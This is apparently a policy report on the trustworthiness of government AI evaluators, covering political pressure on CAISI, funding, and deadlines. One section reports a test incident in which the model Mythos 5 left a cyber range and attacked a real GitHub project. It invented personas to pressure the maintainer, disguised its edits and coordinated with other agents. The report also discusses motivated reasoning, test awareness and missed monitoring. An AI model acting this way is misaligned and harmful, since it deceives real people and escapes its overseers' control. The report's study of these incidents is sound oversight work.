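Governments also want their own country's developers to win. The clearest example in 2026 is CAISI's one-sided chart of DeepSeek V4 Pro's results, though this preference affected the presentation more than the measurements, which mostly matched other evaluators' results on the same benchmarks. Britain launched a £500 million fund for domestic AI start-ups in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). UK AISI may therefore one day test a model that its own government helped to pay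 for.

The National Security Agency (NSA) has a more direct conflict of interest. The executive order of June 2026 made it, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury jointly responsible for setting up classified tests of advanced models. The NSA protects American systems, but it also breaks into foreign ones using software flaws that nobody has fixed. It had exploited one such flaw in Windows for years before its tool leaked, and in 2017 the WannaCry attack used the tool to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. Such an agency might understate a model's ability to find flaws so that it can keep using the model quietly, or exaggerate the danger so that nobody else gets access.

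The closest thing to a documented use of AI in such operations in 2026 is second-hand. RUSI mentions claims that the military used AI models in the operation to extract Nicolás Maduro from Venezuela, though that operation may not have been a cyberattack. The NSA's tests are classified, so outsiders could not tell whether the agency's own needs had affected a result.

Government ownership of shares in AI companies is still mostly a prospect. President Trump reportedly discussed government stakes with people in the industry, but no details were public by July 2026. A Senate bill, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would transfer half the equity of certain AI companies to a public fund, along with voting rights and board seats. The Congressional Research Service also lists investments that the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has made or announced in other technology companies,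 including $8.9 billion in Intel. Nvidia and AMD reportedly got permission to export chips after they agreed to share revenue with the government, an arrangement in which the government earns money by approving exports that it also judges for safety.

A developer that pays for an evaluation nearly always wants it to find the model safe enough to release. A government's interests are less predictable, because it may want a harsh finding about one company, a mild one about another and an accurate one about a third. The regulator therefore has to ask what the government wanted from each test.

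### Secrecy and accountability

The June order applies to models above a classified threshold. RUSI objects that companies and other countries cannot see the criteria, and contrasts this with the European AI Office, whose powers to request information and evaluate models are set out in published law. Secrecy also weakens the argument from special knowledge, because if officials conclude that a model is dangerous based on intelligence they cannot reveal, no outside evaluator can tell whether the intelligence supports that conclusion.

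A government evaluator can usually solve part of this problem by separating what the model did from what officials know about an enemy. The evaluator seldom needs to keep the number of attempts, the token budget or the success rate secret from a regulator, even when the reason for choosing a task must be secret. Outsiders with security clearance could check whatever must stay secret.

Accountability to elected officials can also make evaluators less neutral, because a minister who can dismiss them for careless work can also do so over inconvenient findings. CAISI has come under political pressure, and companies have ways to influence a public body too. The Brennan Center adds that it is unclear who would prevail if the government's testers and a developer still disagreed at the end of the order's 30-day testing period. Influential figures around the president could then intervene, and developers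 could appeal to him directly.

### UK AISI's test of July 2026

UK AISI had no stake in Anthropic or its competitors, and there is little reason to doubt its neutrality in the summer of 2026. Its competence is a separate matter. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine exercise to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. Seven models made 122 attempts between them, and in 10 of these a model left the simulation's intended scope and acted against real people and organisations.

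| Model | Attempts | Attempts with unsanctioned actions | Separate actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to hide malicious code in software that other people use, which is called a supply-chain attack. It submitted a code change to a public software project on GitHub and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used them. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

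The institute had deliberately given the models open internet access so they could download tools as an attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Both were common practice, but UK AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the model to treat the task as impossible to solve within the rules. The test had no purpose-built monitor. The behaviour began on 25 July, and staff discovered it on 28 July only because general security software detected data leaving through the anonymity network Tor. They contained the incident within about an hour.

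This account is frank, and most of the admissions hurt the institute, which makes them credible. But UK AISI also defends itself somewhat, calling itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and presenting the episode as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover. It does exist to uncover such behaviour in models, but it had not meant to expose real people to it.

### Two reports on the same incident

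UK AISI and Anthropic each had a reason to blame the other, because the institute's mistakes mattered less if the model was at fault, and customers had less reason to worry about the model if the test was at fault. In its first response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for a conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely.

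Both published fuller investigations on 23 October. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated replay of the incident. The researchers edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on during its long task, then let it continue. Some edits stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

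The researchers concluded that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning". It gave bad arguments more often than other models, and the clearly invalid ones all supported the view that its target was simulated. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants that the project's maintainer must be an AI agent, though many human programmers keep such files.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) agrees on the basic facts, including the nine runs out of 43. It emphasises that UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models were off. But Anthropic also ran its own replays, and Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of them, compared with 0–13% for three other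 models. This finding goes against Anthropic's interest, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the test setup alone caused the attack.

The two organisations disagree more about the newer models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) identifies the dispute as whether these models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested. UK AISI found that, in 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, and its successor Mythos 5.1 in only 0.3%. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the improvement to training. Their caution fits the evidence better, and Anthropic, which sells the newer models, has an obvious interest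 in crediting the training.

Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute also seem to contradict each other about monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. The institute's researchers wrote that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed such behaviour, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. The researchers' statement comes from Anthropic's analysis of an earlier incident in its own testing, so both could be true.

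The two reports were not fully independent, though Kumari overstates the cooperation by calling them a joint review. The teams shared transcripts and discussed their findings, and UK AISI didn't know enough about Anthropic's training to establish why the model behaved as it did. Their agreement is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two teams that had never spoken. UK AISI also gave the transcripts to METR for a separate review.

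### Competence after the incident

Private evaluators had made similar mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real systems during tests that an evaluation partner had built. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic missed one of the four cases when it first searched about 141,000 transcripts, and found it weeks later while assembling material for METR. So the July incident shows that a public body is not necessarily more careful, but it is no reason to prefer commissioned evaluators.

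UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). But some of the safer methods produce weaker evidence. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI used another AI model to simulate the whole environment, so nothing could reach a real person. GPT-6 Astra attempted to deliver malicious code in 32% of samples, but in 89% its reasoning included the claim that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network.

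Setup errors also continued. In December UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the institute's caveat that a misconfigured router let the attacker reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. This made the task easier than intended, so the result may overstate what the models can do. July's faulty prompt, which told models that a solvable task was impossible, could have made a capability score too low. Errors from carelessness can go either way, unlike errors from bias, which tend to favour one side, so a regulator needs the technical details to tell which way they went.

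### When to set the presumption aside

The best argument for the presumption is practical. A regulator can't investigate every evaluator's motives from scratch, and a developer chooses the evaluators it commissions but not the ones its government uses. Public evaluators can also combine test results with intelligence that nobody else has, and a legislature can make them explain their mistakes. If two findings are equally well documented and nothing suggests that the government wanted a particular answer, a regulator can reasonably start by assuming that the public evaluator had less reason to skew its result. That assumption covers only motive, so the public evaluator still has to show that its test was sound.

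Any of these facts should be enough to rebut it:

- The government has a contract dispute, an investment or a revenue-sharing deal with the developer or one of its competitors.
- Officials announced their conclusion before the test, or people outside the testing team chose the tasks or changed the report.
- The evaluator will not show the regulator its methods and transcripts, even in confidence.
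- The department acted against the advice of its own testers, or without asking them. *Marsh* protects an agency that relies on its experts, which is little help to one that ignores them.
- The government applied a standard to one developer that it did not apply to others with similar models.
- The agency that wants to use the model for its own operations also controlled the test.

After that, the regulator should judge the government's finding like anyone else's, by its methods and data. The finding may still be correct.

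The export controls on Fable 5 would fail this test. The government was in a dispute with Anthropic over military contracts, it published no technical evidence, and according to Anthropic, the government's own testers had praised the safeguards. UK AISI's investigation of Mythos 5 would pass. The institute had a reputation to protect, but it published its mistakes, and the developer's replays support the institute's main conclusion.

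## Has politics changed what the US government's evaluators test and publish?

Politics has changed both what the evaluators test and what they publish. In 2026 the White House removed one head of CAISI after four days and reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The public record shows officials choosing what CAISI tests and suppressing its results. Critics fear that officials also alter results, but nobody has published evidence of this.

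### Control of CAISI

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, he complained that officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the body's main role as largely unchanged. But NIST now says CAISI's mission includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. CAISI therefore promotes American AI while also judging how it compares with Chinese AI.

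In April 2026 the White House asked Collin Burns to resign four days after he became CAISI's director. The Washington Post reported that it did so after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. The administration was then in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Hostility to the company explains the removal at least as well as a general concern about conflicts of interest. A developer's recent employee arguably should not run the tests of its models, but Burns could have stood aside from Anthropic's cases. CAISI also kept Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Christiano had left OpenAI years earlier, so the comparison is imperfect.

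Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, replaced Burns. In May, White House officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while they completed an executive order on AI. President Trump signed the order on 2 June. It put other agencies in charge of classified testing.

A week later, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by the Hindustan Times, reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the order. CAISI continued to test models internally.

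Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. Representative Ro Khanna later called this an ouster, but a Commerce Department official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. NIST director Arvind Raman became acting head of CAISI, which still had no permanent head in November.

On 8 November, ABC News carried an Associated Press (AP) report that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP cited two anonymous former officials who knew about the discussions. The accounts of the publication halt also came from unnamed people, but CAISI's later output is mostly consistent with those accounts.

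### What CAISI published after June

CAISI published two model assessments after the reported halt, both on Chinese models. Its report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 appeared on 17 July, and its joint report with UK AISI on Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on 23 July. CAISI appears to have published no others by late November, although the two institutes updated the K3 page in August. Scale, not CAISI, published the DualChem chemistry tests in October.

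Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former official who led the State Department's AI diplomacy, counts five CAISI reports on Chinese models since January 2025, which are listed in the table.

| Date | Model assessed | Chinese Communist Party positions scored? | American models used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Yes | OpenAI and Anthropic models |
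| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Yes | GPT-5, Opus 4 and gpt-oss |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Apparently not | GPT-5, Opus 4.6 and others |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | No | GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and others |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | No | Leading models, not named |

CAISI seems to have stopped publishing reports on American models before the halt in June 2026. It had published them under its old name, and NIST's list of publications includes pre-release tests run jointly with the British institute at the end of the Biden administration. Since the centre became CAISI, its public reports have apparently used American models only as a standard of comparison. The focus on Chinese models therefore predates the halt, though the halt made that focus harder to correct.

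The public sometimes learns about CAISI's tests only from the developers, as it did with Fable 5's safeguards. Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered but none that CAISI had. CAISI may have found none, or may not have wanted its findings made public.

Officials do not seem to have explained why the two July reports could be published. One possible reason is that a report on an open-weight model reveals little that others could not discover themselves. Another is that UK AISI co-wrote the K3 report and could have published its own results. A third is that officials were happy to publish evidence of Chinese weakness. All three may have played a part, but only the third would be a reason to distrust the choice of which reports to publish.

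Publishing only some results can mislead readers even if every published result is correct. Suppose CAISI assessed ten Chinese models, found that seven lagged behind the American frontier and three matched it, and published only the seven reports. Readers would overestimate the American lead. Nobody has shown that CAISI did this, but outsiders cannot rule it out without a list of the assessments it completed.

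The government had withheld or delayed AI test results before 2026. In October 2024, researchers at a NIST exercise found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave and weaknesses in a federal standard for evaluating such systems. NIST finished its report on the exercise near the end of the Biden administration but had not published it by August 2025. MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) attributes this to possible conflict with the new administration's policies.

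Results on Chinese models could also be held up. According to a first-hand account in Just Security, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive. The delay kept the results from the public as effectively as a ban would have, but it is weaker evidence of a political motive.

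### Testing for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party

The clearest example of a politically chosen test is CAISI's measure of how far Chinese models agree with the Chinese Communist Party. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models for censorship and alignment with party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate".

CAISI asks a model a set of questions and calculates the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that its answers agree with. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese, it was as censored as DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, but it was less censored in English.

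The result is useful to a company that wants to build a news or education service on a Chinese model. But repeating party positions is not a dangerous capability, and a poor score does not show whether a model can help with a cyberattack. Models from developers subject to Chinese censorship are also much more likely than American models to do badly on this test. A balanced study of political bias would examine whether American models favour their own government's positions too.

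CAISI reported the results more carefully than some of its supporters did. It found Kimi K2 Thinking relatively uncensored in English, which contradicts one supporter's claim in Just Security that alignment with the Chinese Communist Party was deepening with every new Chinese model, in Mandarin, English and other languages. CAISI also warned that these scores should not be compared with those in its September report, because it had expanded its set of questions.

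Political bias may not survive when companies build new models from Chinese ones. The AI company CTGT trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. When asked about Uyghur detention camps, a DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence they existed, while the derived model answered that there was evidence of internment. CTGT sells customised models, so it has a commercial interest in the question, though it does not base them on Chinese models.

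CAISI has since dropped the subject from its public reports. Khanna asked Lutnick why in an August letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). The June halt probably did not cause this, because the May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro already seems to have omitted the subject. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* lists only that report's five technical fields. CAISI may have stopped the tests or only stopped publishing their results. Either way, the omission is odd if officials wanted the reports only to embarrass China.

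### How politicians used the reports

Lutnick drew a much broader conclusion from CAISI's first DeepSeek report than its tests could support. In NIST's official release, he said the report "is clear that American AI dominates". The next day he posted that DeepSeek's weaknesses, especially in cyber and software engineering, showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", according to Tom's Hardware.

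But CAISI had tested three models, all from DeepSeek, and they did not include the company's new V3.2. A model that scores low on cyber skills is also less useful to an attacker, so the low score is a poor argument that the model is dangerous. The security shortcomings the report found were a better reason for caution.

The Kimi K3 report needs at least as much care. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported the headline comparison, an ExploitBench score of 32.2% for K3 against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. A summary like Lutnick's would leave out several caveats that UK AISI and CAISI included or that follow from their methods:

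- The tests covered only cyberattacks.
- The estimate of K3's overall cyber ability came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, all about exploiting flaws. The other models' estimates drew on more tasks in more areas, so K3's margin of error is larger.
- The American models ran without the system-level safeguards that their public users face, while K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For an ordinary attacker, the practical gap is probably smaller than the scores suggest.
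- As Shen points out, the leading American models are unnamed, which makes the comparison harder for outsiders to check.

Politicians used K3 to support very different arguments. On 17 July the White House adviser David Sacks warned that the United States was in danger of losing the AI race because K3 had topped a ranking for front-end coding. He was arguing for light regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Six days later, a CAISI report rated K3 well behind the leading American models at cyberattacks. Khanna then cited the report's finding on K3's safeguards as evidence of a security risk.

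These claims are compatible, but the report fit poorly with Sacks' alarm about Chinese progress, which is some evidence that nobody had tailored it to his message. It suited Lutnick better, because his department had been advertising American superiority.

### The case for secrecy

The administration's best argument for restricting CAISI's reports is that details of a dangerous model could help attackers. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. A brief pause in publication would make sense while the agencies agreed on what was safe to release.

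Implementing an order is a weaker justification for publishing almost nothing for five months. UK AISI has published success rates for named American models on a simulated corporate network without giving readers instructions for an attack. CAISI's K3 report did much the same for a Chinese model. If officials think the American results are more sensitive, they could publish the scores and withhold the prompts and transcripts.

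The halt may have been partly about who controls testing. Some officials told The Wall Street Journal that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations. Others resented the new process because they thought CAISI was already doing that work. The White House replied that many agencies were contributing and the entire administration was working closely together, which did not explain why publication had to stop.

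Members of both parties objected. On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd urged Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI continue its work and publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd supported a role for the NSA but argued that public findings help researchers and companies (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask for the specific reasons, by 1 September, for both directors' departures, the deleted web page and the halt.

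The two letters make it harder to dismiss the complaints as partisan. They also show political pressure from Congress. In the letters, Budd praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones, and Khanna wanted more tests of Chinese propaganda. Neither asked for reports devoted to the dangers of American models, although CAISI has much better access to those models than outside researchers do.

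### Closeness to the White House

CAISI could gain influence if it reports to the White House. ABC News cites the view that this might bring it more prominence and perhaps more funding. Its influence was limited in June, when the government restricted Claude Fable 5. Transformer reports that Fall was briefed on the model's abilities and that CAISI seems to have tested it days before Anthropic withdrew it. But the tests apparently had little effect on the decision to restrict the model, which came out of a struggle among people with access to the president.

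A direct line to the White House could have brought the technical evidence to the people making that decision. But it would also make it easier for political staff to ask for changes before anyone else saw a report. An informal line makes this risk worse because there may be no record of who gave an instruction. Critics told the Associated Press they feared CAISI might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Burns's removal points to a different danger, that officials might use the centre against a company they dislike.

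### Did anyone alter a result?

CAISI's published reports include results that someone trying to prove American superiority would have had reason to remove. In December 2025, the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on the mathematics benchmark SMT 2025, above the 91.8% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5. The Decoder notes that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini in five of seven tests. In July 2026, CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks and agent hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested (CAISI, 2026).

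Outsiders have also checked some of the numbers. CAISI's scores mostly matched those of Chinese developers on shared benchmarks, and UK AISI put its name to the K3 report. The Decoder suspected a political agenda because CAISI reported that China was falling further behind, while an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap. The two used different benchmarks, so the disagreement is better evidence that the choice of tests affected the result than that CAISI altered scores.

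These checks cover only the assessments that CAISI published. A regulator can therefore give CAISI's published measurements of Chinese models considerable weight, provided it reads the methods rather than the minister's summary. It should draw no conclusion when CAISI publishes nothing about an American model, because outsiders can't tell whether an unpublished result was clean or worrying. If the regulator has the authority, it should ask for a dated list of completed assessments, the testers' original drafts and the names of any officials who requested changes.

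## What do shortages of money, staff and time do to a government evaluation?

A shortage of money, staff or time usually makes a government evaluator more likely to report that it found no danger, even if nobody interferes with its work. A team with few resources tries fewer ways of drawing out a model's abilities, leaves some risks untested and brings in private firms to fill the gaps. Deadlines add to these problems. In one well-known study, drugs that American regulators approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. A regulator can usually trust a rushed test that finds a danger, but should be slow to trust one that finds none.

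### Budgets and staff

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, as ABC News reported in November 2026. In July, Transformer had put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer counted CAISI's funding as $15 million, including half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Both ratios imply a UK AISI budget of $80–90 million, in line with the £66 million a year given in Mint's *AI oversight*.

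The funding gap between UK AISI and CAISI will probably widen. In October the British government announced another £120 million for UK AISI, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the institute spends that over two years, its annual budget will nearly double, to about fifteen times CAISI's $10 million. CAISI's appropriation has not changed in three years. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* describes a House bill that would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million.

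The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has estimated the cost of CAISI's official duties. A minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year, and one that could do everything the administration's AI Action Plan calls for would need $84 million. The president requested $27 million for 2027, but officials prepared that request before Mythos and GPT-5.5 came out.

| Organisation | Money | Staff |
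|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from the loan in 2026 | Less than a third of UK AISI's |
| UK AISI | About £66 million a year, before the extra £120 million | More than 100 technical staff |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | About 145, of whom 35–37 work on the most capable models |
| METR | About $71 million in commitments, raised over six months | Around 35 |

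The British headcount is the least certain of these figures because it comes from the website veda.ng, which took it from the institute's homepage. The table also leaves out what the NSA and other American agencies spend on classified testing.

Europe has the strongest legal powers but a very small team to use them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the evaluation unit a few days before those powers took effect in August. The Swedish business site Dagens PS, in *EU blir världens AI-polis*, estimated that the work would probably take more than 150 people and blamed the EU's rigid pay scales for slow hiring. The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports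 that the AI Office is adding 38 people to monitor companies, but that number is so close to the unit's existing size that it may be the unit's total staff rather than new recruits.

More money would not solve the staffing problem quickly. IFP's estimate assumes a salary of $195,200, at the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, still said it was short of talent rather than money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. If a nonprofit offering up to two and a half times the government's salary can't find enough evaluators, doubling CAISI's budget will not double the number of good tests it can run.

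### What a serious evaluation costs

IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. It would spend about 7% of the centre's budget on computing. In those proportions, $10 million pays for about 22 people and $680,000 of computing, which have to cover every model and every kind of risk.

CAISI has spent less than about $700,000 per evaluation on average. From August 2024, when it signed its first agreements with developers, to May 2026, its appropriations and the whole of its loan came to about $27.5 million, and it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. The true average must be well below $700,000, since the centre also works on standards and advises other agencies.

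Deeper investigations cost more, mostly because of staff time. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed took about 11 weeks. If five people had worked on it full time at IFP's rate, their time alone would have cost about $370,000. Some studies also need experts who are hard to replace, even with more money. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues, some of them from UK AISI, gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The researchers who had written the papers then judged whether the agents' work was good enough to publish, and few other people could have judged it as well.

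Computing becomes expensive when evaluators let a model use enough tokens to show what it can do. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at its simulated network attack. If an evaluator ran ten such attempts on each of 70 tasks, at an illustrative average price of $5 per million tokens, testing one model would cost $350,000. That is about half of what CAISI could spend on computing in a year under IFP's proportions. Limiting each attempt to 10 million tokens would reduce the cost to $35,000, but the model might look much weaker than it is.

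Developers can reduce these costs by letting evaluators use their models for free, an arrangement METR accepts. Britain's new biosecurity programme will receive £165 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). Such help makes better tests affordable but leaves the evaluator dependent on companies it has to judge.

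### Why scarcity makes models look safer

An evaluator reports the best performance it got from a model, so trying another setup can raise the result but not lower it. IFP notes that finding a model's highest capabilities takes experimentation, because performance increasingly depends on the software around the model. Suppose one in five plausible setups would reveal a dangerous ability. A team with time to try three setups has a 51% chance of missing it (0.8³), compared with 11% for a team that tries ten.

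Both teams might write that they found no evidence of the ability. The first team's finding is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, but a minister who reads only the summary won't know that.

Shortages can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because cheating or brute force can be mistaken for skill when nobody has time to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning. Evaluators still usually err by finding no danger, but a regulator should ask how many transcripts were read before accepting a high score.

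A shortage of money may also help explain why developers' system cards credit UK AISI, but not CAISI, with finding vulnerabilities, though secrecy could explain that too.

### Risks that nobody tests

A small team has to choose which dangers to examine, and readers may mistake a finding about one danger for a finding about all of them. The minimal version of CAISI that IFP describes would test new models for cyberattacks, weapons, hidden backdoors and Chinese propaganda, but would leave many secondary duties undone. Even the $84 million version would put little effort into general ability tests, because industry already does them well. That is a sensible way to save money, but the government would rely more on developers' own measurements.

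The European unit has to cover four severe risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and mass manipulation. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Dagens PS that the Commission must resist putting all its enforcement resources into cybersecurity and loss of control. Her worry is reasonable after a summer of hacking incidents. If the unit divided its roughly 36 people evenly, about nine would work on each risk, and they would have to follow American, European and Chinese companies at once.

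A lack of expertise limits an evaluation just as a lack of money does. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. A team that doesn't understand how the developer gathers training data, for instance, can't audit that work. A narrow test requires less expertise, since an evaluator can measure a model's hacking skill without knowing how the developer trained it. But no government body could come close to matching every role at several developers at a time.

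### Hiring private evaluators

Governments can get more testing from a limited budget by paying or authorising outsiders to test models on their behalf. In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute authorised Scale AI as its first outside evaluator. Scale and the institute would develop the criteria together, and a developer could take the tests once and choose whether to share the results with AI safety institutes. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to spend time and money on their own testing facilities and still would not meet demand, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*.

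The arrangement saved resources but brought back several weaknesses of commissioned evaluations. Scale mainly sold training data to AI developers, so its customers included the sort of company it would test. Developers could keep bad results to themselves. The planned tests covered mathematics, reasoning and coding, which give only indirect evidence of dangerous capabilities. In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive. A government therefore needs to check who owns a contractor during the contract as well as before it.

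The European AI Office depends on outsiders even more. METR advises it on loss of control, and FAR.AI is developing tests for a consortium that works for the office on manipulation. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, recommended a $500,000 grant that helps pay for FAR.AI's part. It also recommended $200,000 for Apart Research, another nonprofit, to run manipulation tests, because it believed the office lacked the capacity to enforce its own rules.

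FAR.AI has relevant experience. It found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence while refusing a direct request to do the same thing. After Google learned of this, it cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. But FAR.AI also tests models for developers before release. A regulator using a test that carries the government's name should still find out who designed it, who ran it and who paid them.

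### What drug approvals show about deadlines

The best evidence on review deadlines comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1992 Congress let the agency collect fees from drug companies in return for faster reviews. The FDA agreed to act on most standard applications within 12 months, later cut to 10, and on most urgent ones within six. It could still reject a drug or ask for more evidence at the deadline.

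Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals began to bunch in the weeks just before the deadlines. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times:

| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
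| Manufacturer discontinued at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because very few drugs had these problems. Moving two or three drugs from one group to the other could change the ratios a great deal. FDA staff challenged the analysis, partly over its data, in a letter to the same journal. Carpenter and his co-authors revised their data in response but stood by their main conclusion. The exact ratio of 5.5 is a poor basis for calculations about other drugs, let alone AI models.

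The study also can't prove that haste caused the problems. Drugs that are hard to judge may take reviewers most of the available time, and they might do worse no matter when they were approved. But the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which is some evidence against this explanation.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Their evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines may cut short the last stage of discussion. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals in several countries rose in December, at the end of the month and before major holidays. Drugs approved at those times had more harmful effects, although no law required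 the agencies to finish by then. So removing a legal deadline would not necessarily stop officials from rushing to finish.

### Deadlines for testing AI

President Trump's order of June 2026 lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026). Executives and the former White House adviser David Sacks objected to the draft, mainly because they thought it would slow American companies in their race with China.

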